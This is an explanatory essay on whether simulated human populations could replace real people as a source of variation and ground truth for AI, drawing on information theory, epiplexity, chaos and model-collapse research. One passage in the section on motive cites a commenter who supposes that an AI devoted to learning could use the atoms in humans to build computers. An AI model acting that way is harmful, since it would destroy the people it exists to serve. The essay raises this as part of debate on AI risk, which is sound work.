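# Can simulated human populations replace real people as a source of variation and ground truth for AI?

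## What is the claim, and who makes it?

A simulated population is a set of artificial stand-ins for people. A stand-in can be as simple as a dot that moves around a map by three rules, or as elaborate as a language model (a program trained to predict text) that is given the transcript of a long interview with a real person and answers new questions as that person might. Researchers use simulated populations to try out surveys and experiments, and AI developers use them to train and test systems that will later deal with the public. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that several companies already offer access to synthetic survey respondents.

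Beyond the practical uses of simulation, writers disagree about whether AI will always depend on people. Today's language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Some writers think this dependence is permanent, because a computer can only rearrange what people have put into it, while living people keep producing things that no program would have produced. Others think that good simulations, or newly designed minds, could fully replace people as a source of variation and ground truth.

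The best-known person on the first side is Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models. Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said that an AI that eliminated people would gain a very small number of extra robots and "lose the information associated with humanity". Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that being interesting may not protect people, since many scientists are curious about fruit flies and the flies rarely fare well.

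### Two jobs

People might supply a learning system with two different things. The first is variation, the differences among examples or situations that the system can learn from. For example, a robot that has practised only around tall, patient adults will probably do badly with a toddler. The second is ground truth, the facts used to check a model's output. For claims about people, the ground truth is what people actually do, say or want.

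A simulation can be an ideal source of training data and still give wrong answers about the thing it simulates. *Virtually Impossible*, a paper by Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues against drawing conclusions about real humans from simulated ones, uses the example of a nineteenth-century pocket watch and a digital copy of it. Anyone who observes the dial for a few hours can work out how fast each hand turns and reproduce the motion in a few lines of code. The copy is ideal for training a program to read the time from pictures. It can show all 43,200 positions that the hands take up in twelve hours, second by second, and every picture comes with the right answer because the code placed the hands. But the copy can't show what would happen to the real watch if the hairspring were tighter or if nobody wound it for a week. The copy keeps running after the unwound watch would have stopped, and generating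 more pictures from it won't correct that error.

Ground truth is always truth about something. The code determines what is true of the pictures it draws, just as the rules of chess determine who has won a game, but it doesn't determine what is true of the brass watch. Rules like these are one kind of verifier, which is anything that checks an output independently of the model that made it.

A source can also provide ground truth without variation. One person's ballot records exactly how that person voted, but it is only one example.

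Writers on this subject lean on three quantities from information theory, and they often slide from one to another. Entropy, Claude Shannon's measure, is the unpredictability of a source in bits. If a source X produces outcome x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information measures how much an observation Q reduces uncertainty about a particular target X:

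I(Q; X) = H(X) − H(X | Q),

where H(X | Q) is the uncertainty about X that remains after the observation. A thousand coin tosses carry a thousand bits of entropy and no information at all about how a town will vote. Even bits about a real target differ in their use. As Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, point out, ten bits about tomorrow's weather count the same as ten bits about which treatment will extend a patient's life.

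The last quantity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The first billion digits of π look random, but a short program can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small. The shortest program that outputs a record of a billion coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

These distinctions matter when someone values people for being unpredictable. The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) calls humanity a "high-entropy data source", but a tossed coin is one too. The post's whole argument depends on its further claim that human unpredictability is informative as well as noisy.

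### From scripted agents to emulated brains

The simplest simulated people are scripted agents, which follow rules a programmer wrote. A pedestrian in a traffic simulator, for example, might step off the kerb whenever the gap between cars exceeds four seconds. The rules, along with any random numbers the programmer feeds in, determine everything such a population does.

Language models made a richer kind of simulated population possible. A researcher can give a model a persona, which is a description of a person, so that it answers or acts as that person might. In early work that *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) summarises, Argyle and colleagues gave models sociodemographic backstories and compared the spread of their answers with that of the matching human subgroups. A digital twin is more ambitious because it represents one real individual. Park and colleagues built digital twins from two-hour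 interviews. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems meant to imitate humans, reports that they did this for 1,052 people.

A learned simulator trains directly on records of behaviour. Olteanu and colleagues mention models that predict the next moves of particular chess players and the decisions of individual Supreme Court justices. A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can train or test an assistant. It can be trained on records of behaviour or work from a persona.

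Brain emulation, at the far end of the scale, is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Musk used the word "emulation" differently when he said on the podcast that he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" were still unsolved at the end of 2026. He meant software that can do whatever a person at a computer can do, which doesn't require a copy of anyone's brain.

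The order only roughly follows fidelity. Olteanu and colleagues separate fidelity (how faithfully a system is meant to capture its target) from specificity (how far the simulated traits are unique to that target) and completeness (how much of the target the system is meant to cover). A model of one grandmaster's play could be faithful and highly specific but include nothing about her except how she plays chess.

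### The argument for irreplaceable humans

No single author sets out the whole argument. Put together from its various advocates, it has seven premises:

1. A learner improves only by taking in what it could not already have worked out.
2. A computer is deterministic, so a simulation yields nothing beyond what its program and inputs already contained.
3. Human lives and societies are too complex for any program to reproduce, short of running them at full scale.
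4. Much of human variety comes from having a body in a physical and social world, and a simulation leaves that out.
5. Only real people can settle what is true of people.
6. No other source, natural or designed, offers variation that is as useful.
7. An advanced AI would want to go on learning, and would want it enough to bear the cost of keeping people.

If all seven hold, an advanced AI would preserve living people and would not replace them with stand-ins.

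The opening steps assume that intelligence is compression, an idea that has circulated on internet forums about AI risk. On this view, learning packs observations into a smaller set of patterns, and running a simulation unpacks them. A system that simulates a crowd may therefore work out further consequences of what it has already learned, but it gets no new evidence about the world. The usual example is self-play in chess, where a program improves by playing against itself but learns nothing about anything other than chess.

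Litowitz and colleagues make a similar claim in a paper that is mostly about the energy and economics of AI. They argue that language models recombine what they have observed, while human activity in physical and social settings generates new data. They therefore describe humans as the open system and warn that "a closed informational system converges toward homogeneity". Their evidence is model collapse, in which models trained over successive generations on earlier models' output lose rare cases and become less varied. This evidence suggests that models need data from outside, but not that the data must come from people. Telescopes and chemical assays can also supply new data, and the paper's own list of what a closed model misses begins with the results of new experiments.

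*AI Needs Us?*, an undated forum essay, treats the premise about complexity most fully. It builds on the saying that the map is not the territory, and argues that the shortest program capturing a human life might be as long as the life itself, and that for many complex processes the only way to learn the outcome is to run them step by step. Its best example is a billiard table, where the first few collisions are easy to predict. Predicting the ninth requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing nearby, and predicting the fifty-sixth, according to a calculation the essay credits to Berry, requires accounting for every elementary particle in the universe.

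A simulation of a chaotic system can supply typical variation even though it can't replace the facts of an individual case. Nobody can compute where the balls in a particular game of billiards will lie after fifty-six collisions, but a simple program can generate any number of games that obey the same physics, and a learner needs only such games to practise billiards.

Kugele and colleagues give the most careful account of bodies and surroundings. They hold that a virtual human could support conclusions about real ones only if the two matched closely enough in five respects: the mechanisms that select their actions, their environments and bodily experience, their personal and evolutionary histories, their social and cultural setting, and their institutions. A judge's verdict, for instance, depends on statutes, precedents and a jury as well as on the judge's brain. Kugele and colleagues accept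 that engineers might in theory meet all five conditions, but deny that they can do so in the foreseeable future. They were writing when GPT-3 was a recent model, and today's systems imitate human talk far better. The pocket watch argument still applies, however, because a closer match in output does not show that the mechanisms are alike. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) concludes that designers should therefore build agents that learn continuously from the real world, including from people.

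Few people dispute that facts about people need to be checked against real people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which comes from a research programme run jointly with a synthetic-respondent company, says that synthetic answers and behaviour should always be validated against human ones. It also notes that people sometimes change their answer when a researcher repeats a question, so a simulated person who always gives the same answer can be a poor copy.

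A weaker claim is easy to mistake for the strong one. *Each Instance of "AI Utility" Stems from Some Human Act(s) of Information* holds that whenever AI is useful to somebody, at least part of the usefulness derives from some earlier human act of recording information. That may well be right, but it only means that AI depends on what people recorded in the past. An AI with a large enough archive could depend on those records without needing anybody alive.

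### The reply

Opponents say that a simulation need only be good enough for its purpose. A stock example in forum debates about embodiment is a world in which every object's position snaps to a grid of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a child growing up there would not notice. Simulation also has advantages over reality. Freethink reports that when MIT trained a cheetah robot, simulation gave the system 100 days of running in three hours. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* observes that a researcher can put copies of one persona into different experimental conditions in parallel, whereas a real person who has been through one condition is changed by it before starting the next.

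*AI Needs Us?* anticipates the objection that an AI could use simulated people instead. It grants that coarse models are good enough for routine tasks, but argues that a small innovation or cultural shift can throw them off. A commenter replied that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but would no longer need them once calibration had succeeded. That reply depends heavily on how long a calibration stays accurate, since people change. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* concedes more than *AI Needs Us?* does. It accepts that simulated agents could replace biological ones if a system could model human behaviour with complete fidelity at negligible cost. Opponents would say that replacing people doesn't require complete fidelity.

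Their other answer is that AI could create variety without copying people. Musk had compared humanity with a slightly larger stock of identical robots, and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that an AI could instead make "a million different varieties of robots". Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argued more generally that things designed to be interesting will be more interesting than things that merely happen to exist, and that humanity, like rocks, belongs in the second group.

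As an argument about variation, this seems hard to answer in principle, though nobody has built the million varieties. It doesn't help with ground truth, because no number of new minds will reveal what a retired nurse in Leeds thinks of her pension. An AI with no questions about people wouldn't need her answer, though, and the commenter limited the claim to purposes that don't "end up referencing humanity or the past".

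### Mathematics, experiment and motive

Only part of the argument can be proved. Premise 2, that a deterministic program adds no information to its inputs, is a theorem if "information" means entropy: for any deterministic function f, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). A similar result holds for Kolmogorov complexity, up to the length of the program for f. The dispute is over whether entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are the right measures. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that both assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By that measure, computation can create information. For example, the rules of chess determine every possible game, but nobody can play well just from reading them. So premise 1, that learners need what they "could not already have worked out", depends on how much computation a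 learner can do.

The claim that human lives resist compression (premise 3) is mostly empirical, though it sounds mathematical. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a shorter program proves that an object is compressible, but failing to find one proves nothing. Experiments can test how well affordable models predict people, how much bodies and physical surroundings contribute (premise 4), and how useful designed alternatives are (premise 6). The need for real people as ground truth about people (premise 5) is close to true by definition, but experiments can find out how many people a developer must ask, and how often.

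Premise 7, that an AI would want to keep learning even if it had to keep people to do so, is a claim about motive, and information theory can't settle it. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* made this point with the digits of π. The only way to know more digits is to keep computing them, so an AI devoted to maximal learning would apparently have to build ever larger computers, and it could use the atoms in humans to build them.

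## Can a deterministic computer produce new variation?

A computer can produce any amount of unpredictable output, even though the same program run twice on the same input will, barring faults, give the same result. Writers who think AI needs living people often take this repeatability to mean that a simulation can't add anything new. They are right about facts, because no amount of computing on old data reveals more about the people it came from. But a learner often uses a simulation for practice, and how much it can learn that way depends on how much computing is available.

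### Where a computer gets its randomness

Most of the random numbers in a simulation come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. The same seed always reproduces the same sequence. JAX, a machine-learning library, makes its random numbers by encrypting successive integers with the seed as the key. John von Neumann said that anybody who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". He was right by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, because a short program containing the generator and the seed can produce a billion such digits.

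Cryptographers use a more practical standard. A generator that turns k random bits into a longer string of n bits is pseudorandom if no efficient test can distinguish its output from n truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of quicksort, a sorting algorithm that can make random choices as it runs. If quicksort ran measurably slower when those choices came from the generator than when they were truly random, timing it would be an efficient test, so the generator would not be pseudorandom.

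The same reasoning applies to simulated people. If a delivery robot collided more often after training among pedestrians with pseudorandom habits than after training among truly random pedestrians, then training robots and counting their collisions would break the generator, because it would tell the generator's output from true randomness. Nobody has proved that generators this good exist. They do exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

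A programmer who distrusts the assumption can use hardware instead. Many processors contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into bits. A kilobyte from an ideal circuit carries 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 bits of entropy, but no information about anyone's opinions. If Q is the kilobyte and X is whether a particular tenant wants a new bus route, reading Q leaves the uncertainty about X unchanged, so I(Q; X) = 0, and the same would be true of a gigabyte. If people were valuable only as a source of entropy, the circuit would be preferable because it is faster.

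Language models get their variety from the same sources. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a separate piece of code uses a random number between 0 and 1 to draw one. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, and at temperature zero the code always takes the most likely token. Asked for a retired bus driver's favourite season, a model might give summer a probability of 0.5 and spring 0.3. The spread of answers among a thousand simulated bus drivers therefore comes from the model's probabilities. If only a fifth of real bus drivers prefer summer, the simulation will overstate summer's share whether the random numbers are truly random or pseudorandom.

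A language model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, even with a fixed seed. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large model divides its sums among many processors that finish in no fixed order, and deep networks can amplify a tiny discrepancy. When two candidate words are almost tied, the discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

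Today's largest models aren't strictly deterministic in practice. Karelin and colleagues think this matters a great deal because, in their view, a fully deterministic system leaves no room for meaning to affect what happens. They also think a computation nobody can repeat has something in common with a mortal creature. They suggest that language models may owe some of their surprising abilities to indeterminism, and they propose a test for lifelike complexity. A system passes if it is intrinsically unpredictable, still responds sensibly to context, and would behave differently without its randomness.

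The evidence that current models pass this test is weak. Karelin and colleagues observe that indeterminism has coincided with recent gains in performance, but larger models need more processors, so indeterminism and performance would rise together even if one didn't cause the other. They also acknowledge that deterministic algorithms exist and are usually just slower. An engineer could run a model deterministically, inject pseudorandom noise in place of the rounding noise, and compare the results. If the cryptographers' assumption holds, no efficient measurement of the model's behaviour should find a difference. Karelin and colleagues could answer that measurements of behaviour don't detect meaning, but then their own test couldn't detect it either.

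### What the data can't yield

A computer can easily produce unpredictable output, so unpredictability is a weak argument that humans are irreplaceable. The stronger claim is that humans are irreplaceable as a source of information about people.

Let X be some facts about people, Y the data that researchers have collected about them, and Z the output of a simulation built from that data. If the simulation has no other access to the people, then X affects Z only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality states that in this case

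I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be added up in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

Anyone who has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. The term I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y). Adding random numbers to the simulation doesn't raise this limit unless they are related to X.

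Suppose half of a town's residents favour a bypass, so each resident's view carries one bit of information. A survey records each view correctly nine times in ten, which yields about 0.53 bits per resident. A simulated copy of each resident repeats the recorded answer nine times in ten and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Each time it is asked, the copy has an 82 per cent chance of agreeing with the real person, so a single answer carries about 0.32 bits about that person's view. Asking the copy a thousand times would reveal what the survey recorded, which recovers the 0.53 bits but does not correct the survey's mistakes.

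Statisticians meet the same limit when they try to enlarge a small sample. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* that records drawn from a generator fitted to a real sample add no Fisher information to that sample. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, such as the share of a town that favours a bypass. Once the real sample is fixed, the chance of drawing any given synthetic record depends only on the generator, not on the true share. The synthetic records therefore multiply the likelihood by a constant, which does not change the best estimate.

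Their main example is the bootstrap, a standard technique that redraws records from a sample with replacement. A pollster with 500 interviews can redraw 50,000 records from them, but she still has only 500 interviews' worth of information. If she treats the 50,000 records as real interviews, her margin of error will look ten times smaller than it is.

A fitted generator can still improve an estimate, because it smooths out random noise in the sample. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) splits the error in such an estimate into two parts. Drawing more synthetic samples removes the part due to sampling. The rest comes from the generator's bias and the limited data it was fitted to, so more samples do not reduce it. In the paper's experiments, the error levelled off as the number of samples grew.

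The inequality is less restrictive than it first appears, because Y has to include everything that shaped the simulation. A pollster who questions characters played by a language model draws on text by many people she never interviewed, so the characters' answers may well contain something that her 500 interviews didn't. Dale and colleagues allow for this case but warn that she needs to know how much real data went into the generator and how much it overlaps with her own. Few users of a commercial language model could find out either of these things.

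A designer can also add general knowledge to the data. Dale and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier on rotated copies of its pictures. From the copies, the classifier learns that an object turned on its side is still the same object, which the designer knew but the original pictures may not have made clear.

New information can also arrive while the simulation is running. If an outside signal S helps decide which outputs to keep, Li and colleagues show that the limit rises to

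I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y).

Random sampling is then useful because it supplies candidates that can be selected using the signal. If X is a body of true theorems, S can be a proof checker, which requires no interviews, but if X is what the people of a town want, S has to be connected in some way to the town.

### Rules, starting states and time

The data processing inequality limits what a simulation can tell a learner about real people. It has nothing to say about a world that represents nobody and runs from a simple rule. Kolmogorov complexity supplies a limit for this case. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, state it for any deterministic system that a program can describe:

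K(state at time t) ≤ K(rule) + K(starting state) + K(t) + a constant.

The proof is a program that contains the rule, the starting state and the number t, runs the rule for t steps and prints the result. Only t changes as the simulation runs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that writing t down takes only about log₂ t bits. A billion steps add about 30 bits, and 10⁸⁰ steps would add about 266. By this measure, a simulated world that starts from a few thousand bits of code will never be much more complex than its code, however crowded it looks.

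The bound applies to the whole state, not to each part of it. A program of a few lines can print every possible page of text, including every page anyone will ever write. Most of these pages are far more complex than the program. But picking out one page requires giving its position in the list, which for most pages takes about as many bits as the page itself.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues regard this kind of endless listing as trivial. They propose a stricter definition of open-ended evolution, in which complexity must keep growing without large setbacks, under measures that count random strings as simple. They show that a system can't meet this definition if its behaviour is decidable, which means roughly that a general procedure could answer questions about its future. This restriction is serious, but it doesn't rule out deterministic computers, because some questions about what a program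 will eventually do are undecidable even though each of its steps is deterministic. However, a program with undecidable behaviour may still do nothing interesting.

On its own, the Kolmogorov bound doesn't justify keeping people, because the same reasoning applies to them. If the laws of physics are deterministic and computable, a human life is also the result of a rule, a starting state and a length of time, so the bound applies to people too. If nature contains real chance, people receive fresh entropy from it, but so does a computer with a noise circuit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes the related point that if the processes behind natural data could in principle run on a large enough computer, synthetic data could have replaced all of it. To use the bound against computers alone, an advocate would have to show that people do something no program with a source of noise could do, and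 none of the writers who use Kolmogorov complexity to defend humanity's value has shown this.

### What a limited learner can learn

Both limits assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real learner has. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that a deterministic system should be measured with the version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts computing resources, because it contains no true randomness.

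Even resource-bounded complexity is small for a pseudorandom sequence, because the generator and its seed form a program that is both short and fast. But an observer who lacks the seed has no practical way to find that program. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues) therefore defines information by what an observer can predict within a time limit.

Their definition is easiest to picture as sending a dataset to a friend in two parts. The sender first transmits a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then whatever extra bits the friend needs to reconstruct the actual data with P's help. For data X, the expected total is

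|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. Among all programs that run within the time limit T, let P* be the one with the smallest total. The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, S_T(X) = |P*|. The remaining term, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part of the data that still looks random to the observer.

Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("heads and tails are equally likely") predicts them as well as anything can. Almost all their information is in the second part of the message. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little information in either part. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a secret k-bit seed has only k bits of Shannon entropy. But the paper proves that for an efficient observer, its time-bounded entropy is nearly n, the full length of the output,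 while its epiplexity stays close to constant. A deterministic program can therefore produce output that such an observer can't predict and can learn almost nothing from.

Other deterministic programs create things to learn. The paper's clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for this update. The researchers gave small language models a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the same row 48 steps later.

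Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, which the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, leaving them nothing more to learn. They made no progress on rule 30 because they could not distinguish its output from noise. On rule 54, their predictions kept improving with more computing power. Rule 54 produces small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and a model can learn to recognise them. The three programs are almost identical in length and take the same computing time to run, but only rule 54 gave the models a lot to learn.

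The researchers can't search through all programs for the best one, so they estimate epiplexity from training. One estimate is the area between a model's error curve during training and the curve's final level. If errors fall steadily for a long time, the area is large and the model has probably absorbed a lot of structure. These estimates are proxies, and the mathematical guarantees are much weaker than the measurements. Assuming one-way functions exist, the paper proves that some data have epiplexity growing at least as fast as log n, a very modest rate.

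Even rearranging data can change what a model learns from it. The researchers trained models on records of chess games that gave either the moves followed by the final position, or the reverse. An observer with unlimited computing power would find the same information in both formats. The models learned more structure from the position-first format, presumably because they had to infer how the game could have reached that position. After some further training, the position-first models did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

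The paper stresses that epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular purpose. Learning the collisions of rule 54 gives a model no new information about tenants and bus routes. In the paper's comparison of datasets, web text had more learnable structure than chess games, and chess games had more than small pictures, where over 99 per cent of the information was effectively random. This gives some support for the value of human writing, although the comparison didn't include a simulated population.

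Developers can also aim for learnable structure when they generate data. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) trains one model to produce examples for another. The generator's reward depends on how much each batch reduces the learner's errors on a store of generated examples. Pure noise and trivial examples both bring little reward, because the learner can't improve on noise and has nothing to improve on trivial examples.

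The amount of structure in a simulation depends on the learner as well as on the simulation. In another experiment with rule 54, the researchers compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out the intermediate rows first. Direct prediction worked better at small computing budgets, and those models learned more of the moving patterns as their budgets grew. Past a certain budget, applying the simple rule repeatedly worked better. The measured epiplexity then dropped abruptly, because a model that can run the rule can predict the final row without learning the patterns.

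This counts against the idea that an advanced AI could entertain itself indefinitely with simulated worlds, because it would usually have written the code and would have plenty of computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) shows why having the code matters, using a simulator of market crises. A risk model can learn about crashes from the simulator because it is given only the price movements and has to infer what produces them. Once the model also has the code, there may be very little left to learn.

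But having the code doesn't always help much. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle find perfect play by checking every possible sequence of moves, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, stores what it learned in tens of millions of numbers. Some simulated societies would presumably be more like chess than like rule 54, and an AI that had read all their code would still need to watch what happened.

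Researchers disagree more about how to measure this kind of richness than about whether it exists. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on checking AI results in physics, accepts the classical limits but adds that deterministic transformations can still make hidden structure accessible to a limited observer. The blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) is more sceptical of any measure in bits and favours logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps that a near-shortest program needs to produce an object. It objected to an earlier proposal of Aaronson's that closely resembles epiplexity, so the objection would probably apply to epiplexity too. On either view, computing time can produce something that wasn't readily available in the rule.

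### One history or many

Chaos seems to give the defenders of irreplaceable humans a better argument, since it limits prediction even when the rule is known perfectly. The logistic map is the simplest example. Ecologists use it as a toy model of an insect population, where x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and next year's is

x′ = r x (1 − x).

At r = 4, a small error in x doubles on average at every step, so each step loses about one binary digit of precision. A starting value known to 50 binary digits supports a forecast of about 50 steps, and another 50 digits would extend it by only about 50 more. Two populations that start a millionth apart will usually be unrelated after twenty-odd steps.

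An ordinary computer still gets the long-run statistics right long after its forecast of the particular population has become worthless. Over many steps, x spends about 20 per cent of its time in the lowest tenth of its range and about 6 per cent in the middle tenth, for almost any starting value, and the computer reproduces these proportions. The programmer does have to check the statistics, because they can also go wrong. A close relative of the logistic map doubles x at each step and discards the whole-number part. If a computer stores x with 53 binary digits after the point, x will reach zero within 53 steps and stay there, although in the true system it would almost never do so.

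*From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports a similar result for the Lorenz system, three equations from the study of weather. Its trajectories are unpredictable in detail but trace out a butterfly shape. The researchers trained a language model to predict the system's state so far ahead that about 43 bits of starting precision would be lost. The model saw only 10 bits for each starting coordinate. Knowing the starting state barely helped its predictions, but it learned the butterfly shape reasonably well.

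Besides chaos, *AI Needs Us?* relies on a different obstacle, computational irreducibility, which means that there is no faster way to learn a process's outcome than running it. Irreducibility may well prevent exact prediction of human society. But it only rules out shortcuts, and a computer can run an irreducible process as easily as any other. Nobody knows a shortcut for rule 30, yet a laptop can run it for a million steps. Approximate shortcuts can also exist where exact ones don't, such as those used by the models that learned the moving patterns of rule 54.

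As with billiards, a simulation can therefore supply any number of typical histories even when it can't follow the actual one. A farmer who wants to know whether a particular field will be infested in June needs the actual history, so he has to inspect the field. In the logistic map, following the actual trajectory takes on average one new bit of measurement per step.

*AI Needs Us?* also objects to relying on statistics because rare events often determine what happens in complex systems. Whether this matters depends on the simulator. If it produces a one-in-ten-thousand event at the right rate, a million runs will contain about a hundred examples, which may be more than history has provided. But more runs won't produce any examples if the simulator's rules make the event impossible.

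A simulated history can look plausible but be far from typical, and checking the rate of events is much harder for societies than for a model insect population. The insect model, the logistic map, settles into fixed proportions that anyone can measure. Human history has happened only once and hasn't obviously settled into anything, so nobody can count how often an industrial revolution or a world religion appears in comparable runs.

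Some of what a learner needs is specific to the real world, and a simulation is unlikely to reproduce it. A good simulation of how languages change might produce thousands of plausible languages, and an AI could become very skilled at learning new grammars by practising on them. But almost certainly none of those languages would be Portuguese. To talk to people in Lisbon, the AI would have to learn the words they happen to use. It could get most of these from existing books and recordings, but not the slang that teenagers there will invent in ten years' time.

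## What happens when an AI learns from data it made itself?

An AI that trains only on copies of its own output usually gets worse. It has no way to tell good output from bad, so it repeats its mistakes, and by chance it leaves out rare cases. But AlphaZero became far stronger than any human chess player by playing only against itself. The rules of chess determined who won each game, so AlphaZero could learn to prefer the moves that led to wins.

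This decay is the model collapse that Litowitz and colleagues cite as evidence that AI needs people. Their argument depends on whether stopping it requires people. Old data, new data and automatic checks can all help, and in many cases none of them has to come from a person.

### How copying loses variety

Suppose bedtimes in a large town follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 11 p.m. and a standard deviation of one hour. A researcher asks 100 residents when they go to bed and fits a normal distribution to their answers by maximum likelihood, choosing the average and spread that make those answers most probable. She then draws 100 simulated bedtimes from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those alone, and repeats. Each time, she moves the centre of the curve back to 11 p.m. so only the spread can change.

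The fitted variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average squared distance of the 100 bedtimes from their own average. A sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the estimate tends to be too small. For n samples,

E[fitted variance] = ((n − 1)/n) × variance of the source.

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its original value. A curve with that variance has a standard deviation of 36 minutes. About one resident in 22 in the real town goes to bed more than two hours before or after 11 p.m., compared with about one in 1,000 on the simulated curve.

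Now suppose that 10 of the 100 bedtimes in every round come from real residents. If v is the expected variance as a share of the true variance, its value after the next round is 0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1). This settles at v = 0.099/0.109, or about 91 per cent. A small supply of real data stops the variance from falling further, but the simulated town stays slightly less varied than the real one.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks towards zero in almost every run, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The average stays constant only because a few runs have enormous variance. Random changes in the variance multiply from round to round, so a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original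 variance. In the bedtime example, a typical run with the corrected estimate loses nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds.

Rare answers to a survey question can disappear in a single round of simulation. If one person in 500 gives a certain answer, a round of 1,000 simulated answers has about a 14 per cent chance of leaving it out, and it then cannot reappear in later rounds.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

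Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles, then had it predict the 64 tokens following each 64-token passage in those articles. The predictions formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

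Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on model-generated text had perplexity 20 to 28 points worse. The loss was minor when each new model also trained on a random tenth of the original data.

In the generated text, errors were replacing genuine rare cases. Later models produced more of the text that the first model rated as likely, but also some that it would never have written. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

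The researchers generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and discards unlikely ones before any training. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that error rose faster when they generated text at a lower temperature, which also favours likely words.

The researchers objected mainly to throwing the old data away. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. In one set of runs they replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other they added the new stories to the old. Error rose from model to model when they replaced the old stories, but stayed level or fell when they kept them. Dataset size didn't explain the difference, because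 models trained only on synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers enlarged those collections to match the combined ones.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate both cases exactly. Let c be the error of the first model, which trained only on real data. After n rounds,

error with replacement = c × n,

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

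If each round's data replace the earlier data, every round adds the full amount of new noise. If the data accumulate instead, those from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i² of its full size. The sum of these contributions never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the squared error that a single round adds under replacement, however many rounds there are.

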